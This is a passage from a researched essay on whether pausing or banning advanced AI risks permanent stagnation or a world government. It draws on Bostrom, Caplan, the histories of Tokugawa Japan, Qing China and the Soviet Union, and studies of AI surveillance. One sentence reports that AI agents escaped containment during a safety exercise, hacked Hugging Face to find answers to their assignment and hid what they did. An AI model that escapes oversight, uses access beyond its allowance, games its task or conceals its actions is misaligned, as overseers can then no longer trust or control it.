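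Somin also thinks a few large powers can handle most global problems by agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, greatly reduced emissions of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, without a world government to enforce it. Few countries can build the most advanced AI, so an agreement to limit it might not need many members either. But secret AI development might be harder to detect than those chemicals were, and one violation could do far more harm.

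### The cost of never building AI

Someone could reject all these fears about world government and still think that stopping AI would be a disaster. Suppose humanity never builds advanced AI and lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as comfortably as today, until an asteroid or a supervolcano kills everyone. If AI would have made it possible to settle other star systems and flourish for billions of years, this civilization has lost almost as much of its potential as one that goes extinct this century. Bostrom called this kind of outcome a crunch, or permanent stagnation.

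The argument holds only if most of that future depends on AI and humanity never changes its mind about stopping it. A civilization with 100,000 years to spare would have time to build AI slowly or find other ways to protect itself from asteroids.

Delay alone loses very little by the same reckoning. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years in settling space if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. The long-term future is therefore a poor reason to hurry, even though it is a good reason to build AI eventually. People alive today have more reason to be impatient, because many of them will die before a cure for ageing that arrives fifty years late.

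MacAskill gives a different reason to avoid delay in *What We Owe the Future*, which has a chapter on technological stagnation. As ideas get harder to find, progress takes more and more researchers, and the number of researchers can't grow forever if the population starts to shrink. He worries that progress might stop at an unusually dangerous level, where people can make engineered viruses but can't defend against them. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who would only get tired by staying still and is safest climbing to the top.

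If the risk of extinction at that level is 0.1% a year, a thousand years of stagnation would carry a total risk of about 63%. AI could shorten this period by doing the research itself, as it has begun to do in mathematics.

At the same rate, however, waiting an extra ten years would add only about one percentage point of risk. The wait would be worthwhile if it made the arrival of AI even two percentage points safer. The comparison with a climber also assumes that the rest of the cliff is no more dangerous, but many people who want a pause think AI is the most dangerous part.

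### What the vulnerable world hypothesis recommends

People who warn about such remedies often have Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis in mind. In a 2019 paper, he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will eventually reach capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition, in which governments can't reliably prevent crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and some people would cause great destruction if they could.

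The hypothesis is a conditional statement about risk, and Bostrom doesn't claim to know it is true. He prefers to slow dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones, and doesn't recommend halting all technology.

A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, corrects another common misreading of Bostrom. Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary in one specific case, where a single person could use biotechnology to cause a pandemic that killed billions. More generally, he thinks comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many kinds of black ball. He calls this a considerable reason to want them, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and then discusses their drawbacks.

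Bostrom hasn't called for a world surveillance state, but anyone who finds his hypothesis probable has a substantial reason to want something like one. They would still need to compare the chance of a black ball with the chance that the new authority became a permanent tyranny. Caplan and Bostrom worry about both dangers and differ mostly about which is larger.

### Why a pause differs from a permanent halt

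Governments can lift a pause on AI, but nobody can undo extinction. This favours pausing when the risks are uncertain, unless the pause is likely to become permanent.

Suppose that building AI quickly carries a 10% chance of extinction, that a pause would cut this to 5%, and that a permanent pause would be as bad as extinction. If s is the chance that the pause becomes permanent, pausing is better when

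0.95 × (1 − s) > 0.90

which means that s must be below about 5.3%. If a permanent pause would lose only half of the future's value, s could be as high as about 10.5%.

The chance of a pause becoming permanent depends on who imposes it and how. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a current proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause other advanced AI, according to the senator's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement mentioned an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide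 what they were doing.

Sanders and Casar's summary of their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence broadly, as any AI system that can match human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion would probably include AGI, so a permanent ban would rule out most of the benefits that optimists expect. It would also rule out AI-enforced constitutions and other forms of lock-in that depend on AGI, at least where governments enforced the ban.

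Under the bill, which has not become law, a new cabinet-level agency would monitor advanced AI systems throughout their development and use. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to evade shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

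"Permanent" here means only that the ban would have no expiry date. A later Congress could repeal it like any other statute. Even Prohibition, which was a constitutional amendment and therefore harder to repeal, lasted less than fourteen years.

The pause could end without a repeal once the regulator was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders and Casar's summary gives no deadline for the rules, so a slow or hostile regulator could prolong the pause for years unless Congress intervened, which companies would have strong reason to demand.

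The international part could be harder to reverse. The bill would commit the United States to seeking agreements, and using policies such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. If this led to a global authority with its own inspectors and the power to punish governments, that authority might grow into what Caplan feared. An ordinary treaty would carry less of that risk because its members would remain separate countries and could leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The freedom to leave makes a treaty less likely to become permanent, but also less able to stop a government determined to build superintelligence.

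## Whether stagnant empires fell only to outside pressure

A world government would have no foreign enemies, no richer neighbours and nobody to copy. That might let it stay the same for much longer than past stagnant societies, depending partly on what ended them. Hanson expects large systems to rot from within. If he is right, a world without rivals would still change, if only by breaking down. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, gives outsiders a larger role, noting that the Aztec empire had lasted only about a century when the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Foreigners have also unsettled states without invading them, by frightening their rulers or by visibly living better.

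Tokugawa Japan, Ming and Qing China, and the late Soviet Union are the usual examples of stagnation, though many historians dispute the label. Foreigners played some part in the fall of each. But a government can fall while its institutions survive. The Ming dynasty fell in 1644, yet candidates for office in China were still studying for much the same examinations in 1900.

### Tokugawa Japan

After more than a century of civil wars, Tokugawa Ieyasu won the battle of Sekigahara in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. His family governed Japan for the next 265 years, and much of their policy aimed to prevent another war. They left about 260 lords in charge of their own domains, but made them spend every other year in the capital, Edo, and keep their wives and heirs there as hostages. Warriors, peasants, artisans and merchants formed separate hereditary groups.

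In the 1630s the government forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese, whose missionaries it distrusted. From 1641 the only Europeans in the country were Dutch merchants on a small artificial island at Nagasaki. Japan continued to trade with China, Korea and the Ryukyu Islands.

Guns are the best-known example of a technology that the Tokugawa regime held back. Japanese armies had used them in huge numbers in the late sixteenth century. *AGI and Lock-in*, citing Jared Diamond, describes how an isolated Japan almost completely suppressed them and then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. But in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), the historian David Howell writes that farmers owned many guns, which they used to protect their crops from animals. In his account, the main change was that guns stopped improving as weapons, because there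 were no wars to win with them. A government without rivals may not need to ban a technology to keep it from advancing.

Japan's economy did advance. Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues (2018), in *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874*, estimate that the population grew from 17 million in 1600 to 31 million in 1721, while income per head barely changed. They partly credit new castle towns, a unified currency and a national road system for the economy's ability to support so many more people at the same standard of living. The population then levelled off, and by 1846 income per head had risen by about a third. Officials were lax about keeping merchants and artisans in the towns, which allowed cottage industry to spread through the countryside.

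The estimates are better evidence of growth in farming than of growth in commerce. Few records of industrial output survive, so Bassino and colleagues inferred the size of industry and services from population density and the number of people living in towns. Neither figure changed much between 1721 and 1846, so their estimates for industry and services grow almost exactly in step with farm output, and would do so even if the workshops' real output had grown faster or slower. Even so, with an error margin of about 10% in either direction, their lowest estimate of income for 1846 is above their highest for 1721.

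Ideas changed too. In 1720 the shogun relaxed the ban on Western books, and Japanese scholars later studied European medicine, astronomy and gunnery from Dutch texts. The regime best preserved the distribution of power and status, but even this came under strain. Many samurai, the hereditary warriors, lived on fixed incomes paid in rice and fell into debt to merchants whom they legally outranked. Famine struck in the 1830s, and in 1837 a former police official led an uprising in Osaka, which the authorities put down within a day.

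Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships in July 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned the next year with a larger squadron, and the shogun's government signed a treaty. The government had already been worried for a decade, and had withdrawn its standing order to fire on foreign ships when Britain defeated China in 1842.

But the shogunate fell to two of its own domains, not to a foreign army. Satsuma and Chōshū bought Western weapons, defied the shogunate and took power in 1868 in the emperor's name. Within a decade the new government had abolished the domains and the samurai's hereditary incomes.

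Japan's internal problems were at least twenty years old when Perry arrived, and they had already led to failed reforms and a failed revolt. His visit discredited the government and gave its rivals a cause. This supports the view that outside pressure was necessary. It was not sufficient, because the regime fell to lords who had kept their own troops and treasuries for two and a half centuries. A world government that left its regions with separate armies would face the same danger even without outsiders.

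### Ming and Qing China

The Ming dynasty ruled China from 1368 to 1644 and the Qing from 1644 to 1912. Both chose most of their senior civil officials by examination, a system that dated from around 600. From 1313 the government treated the commentaries of one philosopher, Zhu Xi, as the correct reading of the Confucian classics, and candidates learned his interpretation for almost six centuries.

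Trade policy changed much more. The first Ming emperor banned private trade by sea in 1371, and a successor relaxed the ban in 1567. In 1661 the Qing forced people on the south-eastern coast to move inland, to cut off supplies to rebels based on Taiwan, but they allowed trade again in 1684. From 1757 they confined European merchants to the port of Canton.

The Ming fell to rebels from within. Li Zicheng, a former postal worker, captured Beijing in April 1644, and the emperor hanged himself. Weeks later the Manchus, a people from the north-east, drove Li out and founded the Qing dynasty. China lost about a quarter of its population in the wars of the transition. Yet the Manchus held their first examinations in 1646, on the same texts the Ming had used, because they needed officials to run the country. A society can therefore collapse violently and still keep its old order. Hanson's prediction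 that a world government would rot might come true in the same way, with each collapse followed by a new government much like the last.

#### Whether China stagnated

For much of the twentieth century, many economic historians thought Europe had been pulling ahead since at least 1500 while Asia stood still. Kenneth Pomeranz challenged this in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He objected to comparing the richest parts of Europe with the whole of China, and argued that the Yangzi Delta, around Shanghai, was still as developed as Britain and the Netherlands in 1800.

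Later estimates support Pomeranz's comparison but not his date. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, find that income per head in the Yangzi delta was roughly level with Britain and the Netherlands until about 1700. It then fell as theirs rose, and by the 1820s it was about half the Dutch level. Pomeranz has since accepted that the gap opened in the eighteenth century.

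Bassino and colleagues collected the figures below, which show income per head for whole countries in 1990 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for price differences. About $400 a year was bare subsistence. The dates for Japan are approximate.

| Year | Japan | China | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 667 | 865 | 1,077 |
| 1720 | 675 | 950 | 1,605 |
| 1800 | 828 | 614 | 2,080 |
| 1850 | 903 | 600 | 2,997 |
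| 1870 | 1,011 | 618 | 3,856 |

"Stagnant" describes Qing China poorly. Income per head fell by more than a third between 1720 and 1850. Meanwhile, the population grew to over 400 million, Qing armies conquered vast territories in Central Asia, and farmers planted American crops such as maize and sweet potatoes. Total output grew, but more slowly than the population.

The word "stagnant" fits China's technology better. Broadberry and Zhai estimated China's total factor productivity, the output people get from a given amount of labour, land, capital and education. It rose under the Northern Song dynasty around the eleventh century, when Chinese ironworks were already smelting with coke, but mostly fell under the Ming and Qing. The share of men working in agriculture hardly changed between 1734 and 1898. The productivity estimates are rough because the researchers had to assume that capital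 grew in line with output, and any error in the other figures also affects the productivity estimate. But they found no sign of the sustained rise that had begun in Britain by the middle of the seventeenth century.

#### What ended the old order

Serious revolts began in Qing China before Europeans were a military threat. The White Lotus rebellion of 1796 to 1804 exposed how weak the Qing army had become. Britain then defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842 and forced it to open five ports. The Taiping rebellion of 1850 to 1864 killed at least 20 million people. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations. He took some of his ideas from a Christian tract, so even this uprising was partly inspired by foreign ideas.

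The dynasty and its examinations survived all of this. The government abolished the examinations only in 1905, ten years after losing a war to Japan and five years after foreign troops occupied Beijing. Reformers wanted schools that taught science and engineering, as Japan's did. In October 1911, soldiers in one of the new Western-style army units mutinied at Wuchang, and the last emperor abdicated four months later.

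China is the best evidence that outsiders matter. Rebels could topple a dynasty or come close, but over thirteen centuries no rebellion permanently ended the civil service examinations. Chinese leaders abolished them after a series of defeats by foreign powers, when they also had foreign schools to copy.

### Why China did not break out by itself

Mark Elvin's *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973) attributes China's stagnation to a "high-level equilibrium trap". By the eighteenth century, Chinese farmers were getting nearly as much from their land as anyone could without modern science. Earlier improvements had mostly gone to feeding a larger population, so little was left to invest. Cheap labour and expensive materials reduced the incentive to invent, as did merchants' ability to relieve local shortages by shipping goods along the rivers.

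Suppose a spinning machine costs 50 silver coins a year to run and replaces ten workers. It saves money if each worker earns more than 5 coins a year. If a growing population pushes wages down from 6 coins to 4, a sensible merchant will hire people instead. Nobody then builds the first crude machine, so nobody improves it.

A society in this trap need not decay, because everyone in it is making a reasonable choice. Elvin thought that contact with the modern West broke the trap. Broadberry and Zhai's figures partly support him. Productivity rose between the 1620s and the 1690s, when war had made workers scarce, and fell after the population recovered. Broadberry and Zhai suggest that expensive labour encouraged people to use more equipment, as it had in England after the Black Death. But the Qing also gave farmers loans and tax exemptions in those years and gained new territory, which may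 also have raised productivity. The trap also depends on inventors responding to the price of human labour, so it is a poor guide to a rich society in which AI does the research.

#### Competition among states

Joel Mokyr and Walter Scheidel trace the difference to Europe's politics. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Mokyr argues that European thinkers benefited from living in many small states that shared one intellectual community. A writer who offended his ruler could move abroad and keep corresponding with the same colleagues. John Locke, for example, spent most of the 1680s in the Netherlands. Rulers also competed to attract talented people, so a ruler who suppressed a useful idea mostly helped neighbouring states.

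Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) argues that Europe had this advantage because nobody ever rebuilt the Roman Empire. China's empire also broke up several times, but someone always reunited it. A Chinese emperor could stop ocean voyages with one decree, but no ruler could do that across Europe. When the king of Portugal refused to pay for Columbus's voyage, Columbus went to Spain.

Competition clearly wasn't enough by itself to produce sustained growth. According to Broadberry and Zhai, only Britain and the Netherlands had a lasting upward trend in income per head between 1300 and 1800. Italy, Spain, France, Sweden, Poland, Portugal and Germany belonged to the same competitive system but had no more sustained growth than China.

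A defender of the theory can reply that only one country had to succeed, because others would then have to copy it or fall behind. If each of 20 independent countries has a 5% chance of a breakthrough in a given century, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A single empire with one 5% chance would wait much longer on average. The calculation assumes that the countries are independent and that an empire gets only one attempt, though an empire that let its provinces experiment would get more.

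The Northern Song faced more competition than the Ming or Qing did at their height, because it had powerful neighbours to the north and paid one of them for peace. Its rising productivity is therefore not a clear counterexample, even though it ruled a mostly unified China.

#### The examinations

Yasheng Huang's book *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023) centres on China's civil service examinations. The examinations gave families across the empire a reason to support the system, because any of them might produce an official. The country's most able men also spent their best years preparing for them. Europe had churches, universities and merchant guilds that could sometimes resist a ruler, but in China the most attractive career for an educated man was in the emperor's service. Ambitious students had little reason to study experimental science, even without a ban, because other subjects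 led to better-paid work.

The economist Justin Yifu Lin, whose work Broadberry and Zhai discuss, makes a similar argument. China led the world while inventions came mainly from the experience of farmers and craftsmen, and fell behind when inventions began to come from experiments and mathematics. He blames the empire's bureaucracy and ideological unity for blocking that change in China.

Huang finds that Chinese inventiveness was highest between 220 and 581, after the Han dynasty fell and before the Sui dynasty reunited the country. This fits his theory, because the examinations didn't exist yet, but it fits Scheidel's equally well, because China was divided for most of that time. The Sui introduced both unity and examinations within a few years, so their effects are hard to separate. The Song dynasty is a difficulty for Huang's theory, because it greatly expanded the examinations during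 one of the most inventive periods in Chinese history. The system was therefore at least compatible with progress for a while.

If China stagnated for lack of competition, a world government would have the same problem, since by definition it has no rivals. Huang's theory that the examinations were the cause is more hopeful, because a world government could leave people other routes to money and influence. But if Huang is right, rulers may be reluctant to open those routes, because a single route keeps them safe.

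### The late Soviet Union

Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, a period Mikhail Gorbachev's supporters called the "era of stagnation". The Communist Party kept its monopoly on power, and central planners still told factories what to make.

Soviet planners penalized factory managers for doing well. Harrison (2002) explains in *Economic Growth and Slowdown* that a factory that beat its target won a bonus but then received a higher target in every later plan. Managers learned to hide spare workers and materials. In 1965 the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, began a reform that judged factories more by what they sold and promised them steadier targets. The reform was meant to strengthen central planning rather than replace it, and it soon had problems.

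Estimates of how far Soviet growth slowed differ. Official statistics show it falling from 6–8% a year in the 1960s to 3.5% in the early 1980s. The US Central Intelligence Agency estimated a fall from nearly 5% to below 2%, and the Russian economist Grigorii Khanin estimated one from 4% to below 1%. Harrison prefers the American figures. A related set of estimates shows income per head rising by about half under Brezhnev. Three-quarters of that increase came before 1973, but income per head still grew by almost 1% a year afterwards. Tokugawa Japan never grew that fast, so Soviet "stagnation" would have looked like rapid progress in most earlier societies.

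Soviet stagnation looked like failure because Soviet leaders had always measured themselves against the West. Stalin had promised to catch up with and overtake the advanced capitalist countries. In 1973 Soviet income per head was about half that of Western Europe and just over a third of that of the United States. The Soviet Union then kept pace with the United States but fell further behind Western Europe.

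Economists disagree about why Soviet growth slowed. Harrison thinks much of the earlier growth was recovery from the Second World War and was bound to end. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, concluded that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world for a country with its levels of investment and education. They argued that machines could not easily replace workers under the Soviet system, so each new machine added less than the one before. But Beare, in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a simple error in their analysis and reported that correcting it changed the results substantially. Allen, in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, instead blames disastrous investment decisions and the transfer of research to the military.

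#### The leaders' ages

The Soviet leaders were aging as a group. In late 1979 the party's Central Committee made a 74-year-old a full member of the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country. This raised the Politburo's average age from 69.3 to 69.6, according to Time's *A gerontocracy grows older*. Brezhnev died in 1982 at 75, and his next two successors died at 69 and 73, according to The Spectator. Gorbachev took over in March 1985 at 54. He was the youngest of the ten full members listed that week in The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Communist Party Power Centers* (1985).

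If Soviet leaders had not aged, Brezhnev might have stayed in office for decades. An end to ageing would probably have mattered more to them than to the average dictator, because they were unusually secure. Only Nikita Khrushchev was forced out by his colleagues before 1991. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would last only four more years without ageing, but that average includes many who would soon lose power in a coup anyway.

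#### Why the system collapsed

Slow growth doesn't explain the Soviet collapse very well. In *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* (2002), Harrison notes that output was still rising until the end of the 1980s and that the economy had recovered from many earlier shocks. Most people seemed to accept the system, and even emigrants remained loyal to some of its basic values. Real incomes then fell by a third in four years.

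Harrison explains this with a game between a dictator and his workers. The workers would rather take it easy or steal, so the dictator has to pay for inspectors, rewards and punishments. The arrangement can last a long time and keep output high if workers believe he will punish them. It can fail suddenly if enforcement becomes too expensive or he loses his reputation for toughness.

Suppose slacking is worth 10 roubles to a worker and the penalty is 100. If he thinks there is a 20% chance of punishment, the expected penalty is 20 roubles and he works. If he sees others disobey and get away with it, he might lower his estimate to 5%. The expected penalty is then 5 roubles, and he slacks. Once many people slack, a fixed number of inspectors can catch only a small share of them, and the real chance of punishment falls too.

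In July 1989 hundreds of thousands of Soviet coal miners went on strike, and the government made concessions instead of punishing them. Harrison thinks that year's strikes triggered the collapse of the Soviet Union, which dissolved in December 1991.

On this account the regime fell from within when its leaders chose to loosen their control, and it had not been slowly decaying towards that point. The economist Vladimir Kontorovich, whom Harrison quotes, believed that the system might have survived if Gorbachev's predecessor Yuri Andropov had lived longer or Gorbachev had been less sure of himself. Harrison's game doesn't require foreigners either. The miners were angry about shortages of goods as basic as soap, which they could notice without comparing their lives to those of people abroad.

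Foreign countries matter more in explaining why Gorbachev wanted reform at all. Caplan thinks it was because Soviet officials had seen how much better people lived in the West. Harrison's figures make this plausible, because rulers of a slowly but steadily growing economy have little reason to take risks unless they compare it with something better. The arms race is a weaker explanation. Easterly and Fischer found only modest effects of military spending on growth, and Harrison doubts that it was decisive.

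A Soviet world state would have had the same shortages and ageing leaders, but no West. It might still have faced strikes, but its leaders would have been less likely to see a different kind of economy as the remedy, and might have gone back to punishing strikers. AI that monitored every workplace would also make strikers much easier to punish.

### How much these cases can show

Internal problems weakened all of these governments, and domestic rebels or reformers finally brought each one down. But in 1868, 1905 and the late 1980s, the people who dismantled the old arrangements were responding to foreign power or prosperity. When the Ming fell, the people who took over had no rival model of government they preferred, and they kept the old one. This suggests that decay can bring down a government without outsiders, but that people are much more likely to replace a whole system if they have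 seen another one work.

Three countries are very little evidence for so general a claim, and the cases are not independent. The rise of the industrial West helped end all three, so they are closer to one observation than to three. That rise came from outside Japan, China and the Soviet Union, but it was an internal change for the world as a whole, and it began in a corner of Europe that no empire controlled. A world government would have no outside in the ordinary sense, but it might contain places different enough to play the same role, if it tolerated them.

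People sometimes offer ancient Egypt as a better comparison, and an Econlib reader raised it in reply to Caplan in 2005. For its first thousand years, Egypt had no neighbour that could conquer it. Its central government still broke down around 2200 BC, probably because of drought, weak kings and powerful provincial governors. About a century and a half later, a new line of kings reunited the country and restored much of the old order. This is another case of collapse without lasting change, though few records survive from the period.

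The cases are also a biased sample, because people study them to find out why they ended, so the list leaves out any order still in place. The four governments lasted 265, 276, 268 and 74 years, a total of 883. Four endings in 883 years is an average hazard rate of about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a government has an even chance of lasting about 153 years.

If outsiders were responsible for 90% of that risk, and a world government faced only the remaining tenth, it would have an even chance of lasting about 1,500 years. It would have an even chance of lasting a million years only if outsiders accounted for about 99.98% of the risk. Arguments about Perry or Gorbachev could not establish such a figure, so the cases can support a fear of very long stagnation, but not of stagnation that never ends.

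The argument for permanence has to rest on how AI would change the remaining risk. None of these governments had machines to enforce its rules. They fell because lords had their own soldiers, an army unit mutinied, miners stopped work or a younger man replaced his elders. A state whose soldiers, workers and officials were all loyal AI systems would be safe from each of these, so it would probably fall from within less often than those governments did. But it could also fail in ways no earlier government could, such as through a flaw shared by every copy of the AI that ran it, and there is no historical record of such failures.

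## Whether AI is making autocracies more durable

Autocratic governments already use AI, mainly to recognise faces in public places, so economists have tested part of the argument that it keeps rulers in power. The best evidence comes from China, where facial recognition seems to help the police contain local protests. This evidence doesn't show that the technology makes the regime last longer.

### Police purchases and protest in China

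In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied what police in each Chinese prefecture, an administrative area below the province, bought after unrest. From a database of news reports, they identified 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They combined these with nearly three million government purchase contracts from 2013 to 2019, which they matched to a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition AI.

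When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a quantity varies), police contracts for facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were responding to it. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Something else, such as a change in the local economy, could also cause both unrest and purchases to rise. To rule this out, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people turn out on a particular day but has little to do with what the police were already planning to buy. A statistical procedure picked the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. Purchases rose by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations after unrest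 that these combinations predicted. But one step of the procedure is random, and the median estimate over 100 repetitions was 0.24, so the simpler figure of 0.2 may be the better guide.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases work. Police buy the technology where they have had trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues instead studied weather that usually brings unrest, and found that it brought less to prefectures that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and facial recognition combined with cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone didn't reduce it, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, as far as the researchers could tell. This counts against the possibility that well-run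 local governments simply buy more technology and have fewer protests.

This result is shakier than the one about purchases. In two of the four versions of the estimate for facial recognition alone, it misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In the estimates for AI and cameras together, prefectures with more of both had more unrest in average weather, and had less only when the weather was clearly more favorable to unrest than average. Perhaps police buy more of the technology when they expect unrest. Either way, the study is better evidence that the technology dampens flare-ups than that it reduces total unrest.

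Beraja and colleagues add that they don't take their results to mean China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their data also end before chatbots were in wide use. Facial recognition can identify someone in a crowd, and a language model could also read everything that person writes.

#### Autocracy and innovation

The other half of *AI-tocracy* bears on whether an AI-assisted autocracy would stagnate. Economists have generally expected autocracies to be bad at advanced technology, because rulers may seize successful firms and may lose power when the economy changes. But Chinese AI firms that won their first police contract after a period of high unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, and *AI-tocracy* found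 no sign that other AI firms suffered.

They suggest that police contracts give firms money and access to government data, which the firms can reuse in other products. If so, protests lead police to buy AI, the purchases help firms improve it, and better AI makes protests easier to control. Caplan thought totalitarian societies were bad at producing new ideas and so had to borrow them from freer ones. China is a partial counterexample, at least for a technology its government badly wants. However, the study counted new products, most of which were modest improvements, so it doesn't show that an autocracy could produce a major breakthrough without free countries to learn from.

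### Surveillance for export

A follow-up paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese firms made 250 of them and American firms 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest. They didn't buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years, and mature democracies with unrest showed no such pattern.

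Mature democracies in the data made about 18 deals each, on average, to import surveillance AI, while autocracies and weak democracies averaged between eight and nine. Relative to each country's purchases of other advanced technology, however, China's exports of surveillance AI tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies, and America's do not.

Countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest also tended to weaken their democratic institutions at about the same time. In an article on Interest.co.nz, the researchers say they think both result from a regime's effort to gain more control, not that AI damaged the institutions. They also found suggestive evidence that heavy buyers were less likely to become mature democracies later. But these regimes were also undermining elections and importing military technology, so nobody can say how much the AI contributed.

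### Whether autocracy is becoming more common

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg rates every country's political system each year with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its latest report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025.

| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people living in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
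| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 | 44 |
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |

Re: Russia reports that 57 of the 92 autocracies are electoral and 35 are closed. V-Dem still classes the United States, where the leading AI companies are based, as a democracy, but no longer as a liberal democracy.

The number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, according to Our World in Data, but India's 1.4 billion people account for roughly four-fifths of that fall. If every country counts equally, the average level of democracy has dropped by only 10% since its peak in 2012.

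AI is unlikely to have started this trend. Weighted by population, democracy peaked in 2003, when facial recognition was still poor. The governments now becoming more autocratic rely mostly on older methods, such as media censorship, which 32 of the 44 use. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, observes that the current wave is slower than those of the twentieth century and usually leads to less consolidation and violence.

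These figures also show how common autocracies are, which is different from how long they last. Nord and colleagues find that when an autocracy starts to democratise, it succeeds about 70% of the time. If AI were helping autocracies last, fewer of them might start to democratise. Fewer countries are democratising than in 2005, which is consistent with that effect but also with many other explanations.

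### How long autocrats last

Autocrats were becoming harder to remove long before AI could help them. The average dictator is now about 65, up from 55 in 1950, while the average democratic leader has stayed at about 55. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup finds the best support for two explanations, that dictators live longer and that they have become better at keeping their jobs. He finds less support for a third, that they come to power later in life.

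Autocrats who survive their early years in power tend to stay for a long time. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied the 181 leaders of autocracies, excluding monarchies, who held power between 1992 and 2019. Rulers who reached 65 and had governed for at least 20 years ruled for a median of 30 years. Those who also concentrated power in their own hands ruled for an average of 36.

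#### What abolishing ageing would do

AI-driven medicine might one day keep such rulers alive indefinitely. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, used databases of political leaders to estimate how much longer they would stay in power as a result. He modelled how a ruler's age affects his chance of losing power in a given year, then removed the effect of ageing. He told 80,000 Hours that this added only four years to the average dictator's time in power in the model, which was otherwise about twelve years. *AGI and Lock-in* contrasts this estimate with Caplan's view of succession.

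The gain is small because most dictators lose power to the people around them before they grow old. A new ruler has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk drops as he gets rid of those enemies, stays low for a while, and then slowly rises again, partly because he is ageing.

But a few extreme cases could produce the same average. If 49 dictators out of 50 gained nothing from eternal youth and the fiftieth gained 200 years, the average gain would also be four years. The fiftieth case would matter most to anyone worried about permanent rule.

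Data on long-serving rulers are a better guide to him. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that among those in power for 20 years or more since the Cold War, 31% died in office, revolts removed 24% and coups removed 10%. The table below shows how much longer such a ruler could expect to stay in power if one or more of these risks disappeared and the rest stayed the same. It assumes that the risk of losing power stays constant over time, and it treats every death in office as avoidable.

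| Risk removed | Share of exits | A ruler who could expect 10 more years would get |
|---|---|---|
| Coups | 10% | 11 years |
| Revolts | 24% | 13 years |
| Death | 31% | 14 years |
| Death and revolts | 55% | 22 years |
| Death, revolts and coups | 65% | 29 years |

Eternal youth would therefore help an established ruler more than Sandberg's average suggests, but it would not make his rule permanent. A ruler safe from death, revolts and coups would still face the remaining third of the risk, which includes civil war and foreign invasion. The benefits do compound, since removing death adds about nine years for a ruler already safe from revolts, compared with four or five when death is the only risk removed.

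The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much longer present-day AI might keep a ruler in power. Suppose facial recognition prevented a quarter of the revolts that bring down long-serving rulers, the same proportion by which it weakened the effect of weather on unrest in China. That would remove 6% of the total risk, and a ruler who could expect ten more years would gain about eight months. The comparison is loose, because most of the unrest in *AI-tocracy* was far smaller than a revolution.

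#### What happens when a dictator dies

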